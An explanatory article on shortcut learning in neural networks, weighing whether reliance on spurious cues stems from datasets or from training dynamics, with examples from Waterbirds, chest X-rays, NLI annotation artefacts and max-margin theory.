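# Shortcut learning: whether neural networks' reliance on spurious cues comes from their datasets or from how they learn

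## What shortcut learning is and what could cause it

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to reach the right answer through a cue that merely accompanies the thing they are meant to recognise. The usual example is a cow on grass. People mostly photograph cows in pastures, so a program that labels photographs can do well on "cow" by detecting the pasture, and the problem shows only when the cow is somewhere else, such as a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested this on a commercial image-tagging service. The service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two pictures of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "no person", with "mammal" appearing for one picture and "cow" for neither.

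Beery and colleagues' three photographs only illustrate the problem. To measure it, they trained a classifier on pictures from ten automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, then tested it on the same kinds of animal at those ten places and at nine new ones. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar places and 41.04% at the new ones. Scenery may not explain all of that rise, because the error still went from 8.14% to 19.56% when they cropped the pictures to the animal.

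### How a network comes by its rule

A training set is a collection of inputs (here photographs), each with a label, the answer somebody has assigned to it. The network is a formula with many adjustable numbers that takes a picture and produces a score for each possible label. A loss function turns those scores and the correct label into a penalty. Classification usually uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. This penalty is close to zero when that probability is near one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Gradient descent calculates which way to change each adjustable number to lower the penalty, moves each number a small step that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. The result is a decision rule, a fixed mapping from any picture to a label.

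Statisticians call this procedure empirical risk minimisation (ERM) because it minimises the average loss over the training examples. Below, "standard training" means ERM with cross-entropy and gradient descent. Its only information about cows comes from the labels, which record which pictures contain a cow but not which part of the picture shows it. If relying on grass lowers the average loss as much as relying on horns does, nothing in the procedure penalises relying on grass.

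With only two labels, written +1 and −1, a network can output a single signed number f(x) for an input x with label y. The margin is the product y·f(x). It is positive when the answer is right, and it grows as the example lies further on the correct side of the boundary between the labels. With this setup, cross-entropy equals log(1 + exp(−margin)), which shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

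### Stars, moons and four kinds of rule

Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit the same training examples perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one the training procedure finds. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, the paper that gave the subject its common vocabulary, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy problem to sort these functions by the tests they pass.

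They drew 4,000 training pictures, half showing a star and half a moon, on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. Every star sat in the top right or bottom left quarter, and every moon in the top left or bottom right. Now consider some candidate rules:

- "Say 'star' if any pixel is white" fails on the training data itself, since moons are white too.
- A rule that memorises the 4,000 pictures fits the training data but fails on fresh pictures drawn in the same way. This is overfitting.
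- "Go by the quarter" passes on fresh pictures as well, as long as stars and moons keep to their quarters. It fails once they move. This is a shortcut.
- "Go by the outline" passes everywhere, and is what a person would have meant.

An in-distribution test uses new pictures drawn the same way as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses pictures that differ from that data systematically, such as stars and moons at random positions. Position is the shortcut feature here because it predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions the designer cares about. Many papers call this a spurious feature. Outline is the core feature, which is meant to decide the label and keeps predicting it when conditions change. Some papers call it the stable feature.

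Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on these pictures. One was fully connected, meaning that each unit in its first layer has a separate weight for every pixel. It got 100% of the training pictures right but only 51.0% of the pictures with random positions, about what guessing would give. It had learned to use position. It evidently had not learned to count white pixels, which would have worked on both sets because moons are smaller than stars.

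A single weighted sum of pixels is enough to classify the images by position. If every pixel in the star quarters has a weight of +1 and every pixel in the moon quarters a weight of −1, the sign of the sum over the white pixels gives the answer. No single weighted sum can tell a star from a moon wherever they lie, except by their difference in size. Position is therefore much easier than shape for this network to compute, even though "star or moon" is quicker for a person to describe.

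The other network was convolutional. It slides small filters across the whole picture and then averages their responses, which discards most of the information about where a shape lies. Trained on the same pictures, it scored 100% on both tests, so it was not relying on position. It may have used outline, but counting white pixels would have worked just as well, and only a test with random sizes could show which it used.

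The Gradient's *Shortcuts* (2020), a popular version by three of the same authors, concludes that position and shape are equally valid solutions, so nobody should expect a network to prefer one. This is right about the training data but wrong about networks, and their own convolutional network is the counterexample. The two networks differ in inductive bias, which is everything in the architecture, the loss and the optimiser (the particular version of gradient descent) that makes a learner favour one rule over another that fits the data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues also count the training data as part of inductive bias, but the narrower sense is more useful for deciding whether the data or the learner causes shortcut learning.

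*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how often the feature, used alone, gives the correct training label. Availability is how easily a given network can extract the feature from its input. In the star-and-moon pictures, position and outline both have a predictivity of 100%, but position is much more available to the fully connected network. A related idea is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions of the input first, and sometimes only those. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) documents the extreme form, in which trained networks use only the simplest of several perfectly predictive features.

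### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most of the evidence comes from two larger datasets, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues turned into standard tests in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). For Waterbirds, they cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. The label is "waterbird" or "landbird", and the shortcut feature is the background. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background. CelebA consists of unaltered photographs of celebrities. The label is whether the hair is blond, and the shortcut feature is gender.

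Combining label and shortcut gives four groups in each dataset. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists their sizes:

| Dataset | Group | Training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
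| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

Majority groups are the training examples on which the shortcut gives the right label, and minority groups are those on which it gives the wrong one. Waterbirds fits this scheme exactly, but CelebA fits it less well. About a quarter of the women in CelebA and only 2% of the men are blond, so the best guess from gender alone is always "not blond". Gender helps only alongside other cues, as evidence against "blond" when the face is a man's, so in practice the group that matters is blond men.

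Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on each dataset using standard methods. Average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1%. The networks had correctly labelled at least 99.9% of the training pictures in every group, so they had fitted the 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land without learning much that helped them label new ones.

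The Bayes-optimal predictor is the rule with the lowest possible error on a given distribution. Where the core feature is blurred or noisy, that rule also uses the shortcut, so a network that does the same is doing what it was trained to do. Shortcut learning is more surprising on Waterbirds, because there the bird alone determines the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that in such tasks the best predictor for the training distribution needs only the core feature, and would do equally well on the test pictures. Standard training is meant to find that predictor but, on finite data, fails to.

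Waterbirds and CelebA are both reasonably good benchmarks. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) checked whether such benchmarks make ordinary networks fail, distinguish between remedies, and agree with benchmarks of similar difficulty. Waterbirds and CelebA scored near the top, while some popular alternatives did not pass. But their rankings of remedies agree only mildly, so doing best on one doesn't show that a remedy is best in general. Waterbirds also assumes that the network was trained on its skewed images. According to *SpurLens* (2025), when a large general-purpose model is tested on Waterbirds without that training, its errors may come from the odd look of the collages rather than from the backgrounds.

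### What it would mean to find the cause

Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two ingredients. The data must offer an opportunity, some cue that goes along with the label. And the learner must combine features into a rule in a way that takes the opportunity. A network trained only to tell classes apart can stop at any feature that does so, and need not assemble the several properties that make a cow a cow. (Image classifiers that go by texture and neglect outline are their main example.)

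*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) divides the correlations that allow shortcuts into those that exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing on water, and those that sampling creates, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. More careful sampling would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water, because real waterbirds do live on water.

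*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) states that shortcut learning requires both that core and shortcut features are statistically dependent in the training data and that the shortcut is more available to the learner. These two conditions suggest two kinds of experiment.

In one kind of experiment, researchers change the data and keep the learner the same. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 100%, 95% or 50% of the training pictures. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, 73.8% and 91.9%, respectively. Changes like this are called dataset debiasing, which means adding, removing, editing or reweighting examples so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

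In the other kind of experiment, the researcher changes the learner and keeps the data. Swapping the fully connected network for a convolutional one is an example. Sagawa and colleagues ran another on the ordinary, skewed Waterbirds. They replaced the average loss with the loss on whichever group was doing worst, added a strong penalty on large weights, and got a worst-group accuracy of 84.6%. However, they changed more than the learner, because their method requires a group label for each training picture, which is information about the task that standard training doesn't have.

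Changing the network and changing the training data can each solve the same problem, just as removing either fuel or oxygen puts out a fire. In the star-and-moon case, the convolutional network closed the whole gap of 49 percentage points. Randomizing the positions in the training pictures would also have eliminated the position rule, because the rule would no longer have fitted the pictures. If each change is credited with everything it can remove, the shares add up to more than 100%.

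It follows that "the main cause" means little until somebody says what is being compared with what. Write W(D, A) for the worst-group accuracy of learner A trained on data D. The effect of the data is W(D′, A) − W(D, A), and it depends on the replacement dataset D′. The effect of the learner is W(D, A′) − W(D, A), and it depends on the replacement learner A′. On Waterbirds, going from 95% matching backgrounds to 50% was worth 18.1 points to Kirichenko and colleagues. The new objective of Sagawa and colleagues was worth 24.6 points against ordinary standard training, but 63.3 points against standard training with the same strong weight penalty, which had scored only 21.3%. Anybody who wants the learner to look like the bigger cause can pick the second baseline. (The two papers' starting points, 73.8% and 60.0%, also differ although both used a ResNet-50 and a 95% match, which is a good reason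 not to subtract across papers.)

The effect of changing the learner can also depend on the dataset. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models on simulated data in which 90% of examples followed the shortcut, giving extra weight to the minority groups. Error on the worst group was 28.5% for the best smaller model and levelled off at around 55% for the largest. When the groups were balanced, larger models did better on the worst group than smaller ones. The amount of data matters too. According to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026), a learner given more examples moves from simple shortcuts to complex features once the better fit outweighs the added complexity of the rule.

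"The learner" consists of an architecture, a loss and an optimiser, and evidence that one of these causes shortcut learning does not rule out the others. One common explanation is that standard training tends towards large margins. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) shows that in linear networks, shortcut features can dominate the decision boundary even when the margin is controlled, so this tendency cannot be the only cause. Remedies can be grouped in a similar way, and Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, sort the ones they compare by whether they change the dataset, the network's internal representation or the training objective.

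Three views of what causes shortcut learning have serious support. The first is that datasets cause it, because a network can only exploit a correlation that data collection introduced or failed to remove. The second is that the way networks learn causes it, because standard training and the networks themselves favour large margins and simple, easily extracted features, even when the core feature would be enough on its own. The third is that people never specified the intended task in either the data or the training procedure, so they call a rule a "shortcut" only afterwards, though it met every requirement they had set.

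## The case that datasets are the cause

A learner that exploits a real regularity in its data is working correctly. If a rule that relies on grass then fails on a beach, the people who chose the photographs are responsible, because nothing in the photographs showed that beaches would matter. On this view, a better learner would not solve the problem, because it would only find the same regularity faster.

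### Why the best rule can include the shortcut

Suppose that cows and non-cows are equally common and that every picture offers two yes-or-no cues. The shortcut feature, grass, points to the correct label in 95% of the training pictures. The core feature is the animal's outline, which is sometimes hidden or blurred and points to the correct label in 90%. Suppose also that the cues are independent given the label, so that a misleading background makes a misleading outline neither more nor less likely. Multiplying the probabilities gives four cases:

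| Case | Calculation | Share of training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 0.95 × 0.90 | 85.5% |
| Only the shortcut right | 0.95 × 0.10 | 9.5% |
| Only the core feature right | 0.05 × 0.90 | 4.5% |
| Both cues wrong | 0.05 × 0.10 | 0.5% |

The cues disagree in 14% of the pictures. In those, the shortcut (the grass) is right with probability 0.095/0.140, or about 68%, so the Bayes-optimal predictor follows it. When the cues agree, the predictor gives the answer they share. Its answer therefore always matches the grass, and it is right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the outline alone.

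If both rules are tested in a place where grass is as common behind other things as behind cows, the shortcut, which was the optimal predictor in training, falls to chance at 50%, while the outline still scores 90%. More training pictures of the same kind would not have helped, because the 68% comes from the distribution and doesn't depend on the sample size.

Using the shortcut also lowers the cross-entropy loss. In this example, the lowest average loss a network can reach is 0.325 if it uses only the outline, 0.199 if it uses only the grass, and 0.119 if it uses both. A network that ignored the grass would have nearly three times the loss of one that used both, and gradient descent would push it back towards using the grass.

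All this depends on the shortcut being the more reliable cue. If the grass predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time, the best rule would follow the outline whenever the two cues disagreed, and the grass would affect only the confidence of its predictions. But real pictures contain many cues of varying strength, and a weak shortcut can still determine the label when the other cues leave it uncertain.

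### Telling datasets apart

If the regularities come from how people collect data, each collection should have recognisable marks. Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* with a game they called "Name That Dataset". They used simple descriptions of pictures from 12 collections used in object recognition research, including Caltech 101, PASCAL 2007 and ImageNet, to train a classifier to identify which collection a new picture came from. If all 12 had been fair samples of the visual world, no classifier could have beaten chance, which is one in 12. Theirs clearly did, and they attributed this to differences in the scenes, the photographic style and the framing of objects.

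Researchers then spent a decade building larger and more varied datasets, but it became easier to identify which dataset a picture came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network on a million pictures from each of three web-scale datasets: YFCC (from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (captioned pictures from across the internet) and DataComp (captioned pictures from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk). The network correctly named the source of new pictures 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. As a control, they drew several "datasets" at random from a single one. Telling these apart soon became intractable, since a network could do it only by memorising which picture was in which set.

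They then tried all 20 ways of choosing three of the six datasets, and 16 gave an accuracy above 80%. The four exceptions are the only combinations that include both DataComp and LAION, which both come from Common Crawl. Datasets from the same source are harder to tell apart, as one would expect if the collection process is what makes datasets distinguishable.

The choice of learner made little difference. AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored 77.8% on the original three datasets, and a network with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%. This supports the dataset view, because learners with quite different inductive biases all found the marks.

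It is less clear what those marks are. In Liu and He's user study, 20 experts averaged only 45.4%, which would be odd if the datasets differed mainly in what they depict. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point to resolution. The datasets contain pictures of different original sizes, and resizing them to a standard size leaves faint traces of the original size. In their experiments, networks could identify the source even of computer-generated images with no recognisable content. When they grouped real pictures by content, using features from a network trained to be insensitive to changes of scale, the groups matched the datasets barely better than chance.

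The grouping result probably understates the differences in content, because automatic grouping finds the strongest divisions between pictures, such as cats from cars, and can miss a small but consistent difference between collections. Still, much of the 84.7% seems to come from resizing. This arguably helps the dataset view, because a curator can balance the number of beaches but is unlikely to think of balancing the invisible traces that resizing leaves.

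### Hospitals and pneumonia

A recognisable source becomes a shortcut only when it also predicts the label. A hospital can predict a disease label because hospitals differ greatly in the share of their patients who have a given disease.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays carried the label "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at the Indiana University network. Part of the gap was real, since most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines used on patients too unstable to move. Labelling also widened the gap, because the software that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive when the radiologist had only raised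 the possibility of pneumonia.

The researchers measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH data. It scored this high because in nearly three-quarters of the possible pairs, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other one from NIH.

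A network trained to tell the hospitals apart was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture gave strong evidence of the hospital, but they were not necessary. When the researchers divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, on average about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

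A network trained to detect pneumonia on pooled data from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new pooled data and 0.815 at Indiana. The pooled test score was misleading because the test data contained the same difference between hospitals as the training data. Pooling had not obviously made the network worse at reading X-rays, although people often cite the drop at Indiana as the harm done by the shortcut. The pooled network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone, about the same as networks trained at each place separately. At Indiana it did better than those networks, which scored 0.756 and 0.725.

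A second experiment by Zech and colleagues is better evidence about causes. They built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. They varied only how they divided the pneumonia cases between the hospitals, and trained the same kind of network the same way on each set.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on new pooled data | AUC at Indiana |
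|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did on pooled data and, in general, the worse it did at Indiana. When the hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the gap between the two tests nearly disappeared. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the figures in the last column are imprecise and their confidence intervals overlap. But in the most skewed sets, the gap between the pooled and Indiana scores is much larger than that uncertainty.

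Using data from only one hospital does not always remove spurious cues. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish inpatients' portable X-rays from those of the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers discovered this only by looking through the images afterwards.

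### Hypotheses without premises

The people who write language datasets can introduce shortcuts into them. In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or cannot be true (contradiction). To build SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, researchers showed paid online workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. A later collection, MultiNLI, used the same method on more varied text.

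The hypothesis alone should reveal nothing about the label, since the label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

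The clues came from workers' time-saving habits. A quick way to contradict a caption is to negate it, so "nobody", "no" and "never" became signs of contradiction. So did "sleeping", which contradicts nearly any activity in a photograph, and "cat", probably because so many photographs showed dogs. To write an entailed hypothesis, workers replaced specific words with general ones or cut words out. To write a neutral one, they added a purpose or a reason, which made neutral hypotheses longer.

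Some of the habits may come from the instructions. In the example given to SNLI's workers, a sentence about two dogs running through a field entailed that there were animals outdoors. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most closely tied to entailment in the finished dataset. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts. They note that individual telltale words are rare, so the 67.0% comes from many small habits together.

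Models that read both sentences also appear to benefit from the artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on its hard ones. Some hard examples may be difficult for other reasons. The model must have learned something about how the sentences relate, since 72.7% is far above guessing, but its overall score of 86.5% overstates how much it learned.

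The artefacts also do not depend on a particular classifier or on human laziness. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the words that a newer hypothesis-only model most associates with contradiction. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that the label can still be predicted from the hypothesis alone when language models write the hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences worked much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models' sentences may share patterns that differ from those in SNLI.

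### Tumours and correlated biomarkers

Careless data collection explains the X-ray tokens and the word "nobody", but some shortcuts would remain even if the data were collected perfectly. One example comes from pathology, where developers train networks to predict a tumour's molecular features, known as biomarkers, from microscope images of tissue. This would be faster and cheaper than a laboratory test. Muhammad Dawood and colleagues examined such networks in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2026).

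*AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* (University of Warwick, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer. One of the biomarkers the networks predicted was a mutation in the gene BRAF. It often occurs together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repetitive stretches of DNA. A network can therefore do well on BRAF by detecting MSI, but it will go wrong on patients who have only one of the two. Accuracy fell substantially when it was measured within subgroups, such as tumours with MSI. For some tasks the networks scored just over 80%, compared with around 75% from the tumour's grade alone, which pathologists already assess by eye.

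The networks' drop in accuracy within subgroups is weaker evidence of a defect than it seems. If every patient in a subgroup has MSI, detecting it cannot help distinguish those with a BRAF mutation from those without, so any rule that used MSI would lose accuracy there, including the Bayes-optimal one. The comparison with tumour grade is a stronger reason to doubt that the networks could replace laboratory tests, because it suggests that they add little to what a pathologist already knows.

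*Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a 2026 review of 110 studies, reaches the more optimistic conclusion that ordinary tissue images do contain molecular information that networks can extract. Both conclusions can be true, because an image that reveals MSI contains enough information to predict a BRAF mutation better than chance, even if the mutation itself leaves no visible trace.

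BRAF mutations and MSI tend to occur together in patients, so even a perfectly random sample of tumours would contain the correlation. Removing it would mean deliberately collecting an unrepresentative sample. On the dataset view, then, the data can cause a shortcut even when they were collected carefully.

### Ranking the risks before training

If datasets cause shortcuts, it should be possible to find the likely ones by inspecting a dataset before training a model for the task. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for this called G-AUDIT. It gives two scores to every recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year the picture was taken.

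The first score, utility, measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y, H(Y) − H(Y|A), which is the uncertainty about the label minus what remains once the attribute is known. The researchers adjust it for the number of categories, so that an attribute identical to the label scores 1. The second score is detectability. They train a network to predict the attribute from the picture, then calculate the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. Where the disease affects the picture, they do this separately for each label, because otherwise the network could predict the attribute by first detecting the disease.

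They applied G-AUDIT to a public collection of 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, with the task of separating malignant from benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

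Age is fairly informative about malignancy, but a network can hardly detect it from a picture of a lesion. Skin colour is easier to detect but gives no information about the label in this collection. Few people would think to check the top-ranked attributes, which are probably proxies for the clinic or the camera. The original height and width were highly detectable even though all the pictures had been resized to one format before the audit, which is consistent with what Saleknia and Sabokrou found about the traces that resizing leaves.

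A utility of 0.05 is small, about what a yes-or-no cue would score if it were right 63% of the time on balanced labels. To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial, perfectly detectable mark to the pictures and matched its utility to that of the real attributes. They trained a network on those pictures and tested it on pictures where the mark always pointed to the wrong label. The AUC fell by about 0.2, which is roughly an upper limit because few real cues are so easy to detect or reverse so completely.

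G-AUDIT flags possible shortcuts, but someone with medical knowledge still has to decide which of them are legitimate evidence. A high score also does not prove that a given model uses the attribute. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the method, does provide some evidence of a link. It compared the method's screening results with the behaviour of hundreds of trained models and found that the method reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts that biased the models.

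### Why a cue's presence is not enough

In the Bayes example, the optimal predictor uses the shortcut because the core feature is wrong 10% of the time. If the core feature were always right, the shortcut would not improve the prediction. Grass in the data would then explain how a network could learn to rely on grass, but not why it did so when the same picture contained a better cue.

This objection doesn't apply to chest X-rays. Doctors need a patient's symptoms as well as the image to diagnose pneumonia, and the network trained on balanced hospitals reached only 0.739, so knowing the hospital did add information. Natural language inference is a harder case. People largely agree on the labels once they have read both sentences, so a rule that compared the sentences properly would gain little from noticing the word "nobody". The models that Gururangan and colleagues tested were given both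 sentences, yet they scored over 20 points lower on SNLI's hard examples than on its easy ones. Waterbirds is harder still, because the bird alone determines the label.

A defender of the dataset view can reply that a feature may determine the label and still be hard for a network to detect. If a network trained on a few thousand pictures can identify the bird correctly only 90% of the time, then a background that matches the label 95% of the time is the better cue, and the 68% calculation applies again. This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it concedes that how well a network identifies the bird depends on its architecture and training as well as on the pictures. Even G-AUDIT, which is meant to examine only the dataset, has to train a network to find out which features are detectable.

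## The case that the training objective is the cause

Puli and colleagues call problems like Waterbirds perception tasks, meaning that the core feature determines the label, so the Bayes-optimal predictor does not depend on the shortcut. A network could also bring its cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero using the core feature alone. They therefore attribute shortcut learning to the training, because minimising cross-entropy by gradient descent favours some perfect fits over others, and the favoured ones can use the shortcut.

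### A perfect core feature that training neglects

They tested this on artificial data in which the core feature is both perfect and trivially easy to read. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shortcut z equals y with probability 0.9 and −y otherwise. The input is a list of d numbers:

x = [Bz, y, noise]

The first number is the shortcut multiplied by a constant B > 1. The second is the label itself. The other d − 2 are drawn from a standard normal distribution, independently of the label. A linear model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. With a weight of 1 on the second number and 0 on the rest, it would always be right, on the training data and on any other data.

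Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 such examples with d = 300 and B = 10, then tested it on data with the correlation reversed, so that z equalled y only 10% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly but under 40% of the test examples, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. Its training loss was around a billionth, so training had not stalled at a poor fit.

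The model correctly classified about 90% of new examples in the majority group but only about 30% in the minority group. It had classified every minority example in the training set correctly by memorising them, using a combination of noise values that happened to give the right answers for those hundred or so examples but was useless for any others. A two-layer neural network trained on similar data also scored below 50% on the reversed test.

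### Why gradient descent tends towards small weights

Many sets of weights classify this training set perfectly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which one gradient descent approaches when a linear model can get every training example right. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Once every margin is positive, doubling all the weights doubles every margin and lowers the cross-entropy again. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their proportions settle down.
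2. When margins are large, an example's influence on the next step is roughly proportional to e^(−margin). An example with a margin of 5 has about 148 times the influence of one with a margin of 10. After the weights have doubled, the margins are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000.
3. The examples with the smallest margins therefore come to determine nearly every step. Gradient descent keeps raising those margins relative to the others, until the smallest margin is as large as it can be for weights of a given overall size.
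4. The resulting proportions are also the solution to another problem: among all weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, find those with the smallest squared norm, which is the sum of the squared weights.

This solution is called the max-margin or smallest-norm separator. The tendency toward it comes from the exponential tail of cross-entropy and the way gradient descent moves, not from any penalty on large weights in the loss. It also takes effect very slowly. After t steps, the loss falls roughly as 1/t, but the weights' distance from their final proportions falls only as 1/log t.

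### What it costs to use the shortcut

We can now calculate whether the smallest-norm separator uses the shortcut. A separator that uses only the core feature needs a single weight of 1, so its squared norm is 1.

Now suppose the shortcut contributes s to the margin of a majority example and the core feature contributes the remaining 1 − s. The shortcut's input has size B, so this takes a weight of s/B, which adds s²/B² to the squared norm. On a minority example the shortcut counts against the right answer, so the two features together give (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s, and the noise has to supply the remaining 2s of the required margin.

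High-dimensional noise can do this cheaply. Multiplying an example's list of noise values by itself, entry by entry, and adding up gives about d. Doing the same with two different examples gives a number that is typically around √d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. So take the noise vectors of the k minority examples, multiply each by its label, add them up and scale the sum by 2s/d. Using the result as the noise weights gives each minority example the missing 2s and barely affects the others. It adds (2s/d)² × kd = 4ks²/d to the squared norm, so the total is approximately

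(1 − s)² + s²(1/B² + 4k/d).

With B = 10, k = 30 and d = 3,000, the parts are:

| Shortcut's share of the margin, s | Core feature | Shortcut | Noise | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.263 |
| 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.050 |

The minimum is about 0.048, at s = 0.95, compared with 1 for the core feature alone. Gradient descent therefore moves toward a rule that relies almost entirely on the shortcut and memorises 30 exceptions. The memorised noise doesn't help with a new minority example, which has a margin of around −0.9.

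The formula leaves out chance overlaps between noise vectors. Here, these overlaps typically shift the margin of a majority example by about 0.2. Correcting for them would raise the minimum a little, but it would still be far below 1.

This argument depends on memorisation. Without noise specific to each example, a model can give minority examples a margin of 1 only through the core feature, and any weight on the shortcut makes that harder. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained with and without such noise. Without it, the model began by using the shortcut but shifted to the core feature as it learned the minority examples. With it, the model memorised those examples and never made the shift.

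### What Puli and colleagues proved

Their Theorem 1 concerns n training examples, of which k belong to the minority group. It says that there are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that if

- n > N₀ and k < n/10,
- d ≥ C₁ k log(3n), and
- B > C₂ √(d/k),

then, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the shortcut contributes more to the max-margin separator's output than the core feature does. The separator then gets at most half of new minority examples right.

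A corollary extends this result to models with fewer parameters than training examples, provided the minority group is small enough. This matters because researchers had often blamed shortcut learning on overparameterisation, meaning more parameters than examples. Sagawa and colleagues analysed how smallest-norm separators memorise examples in overparameterised models. But the core feature in their simulated data did not perfectly predict the label, so even the Bayes-optimal predictor would have used the shortcut.

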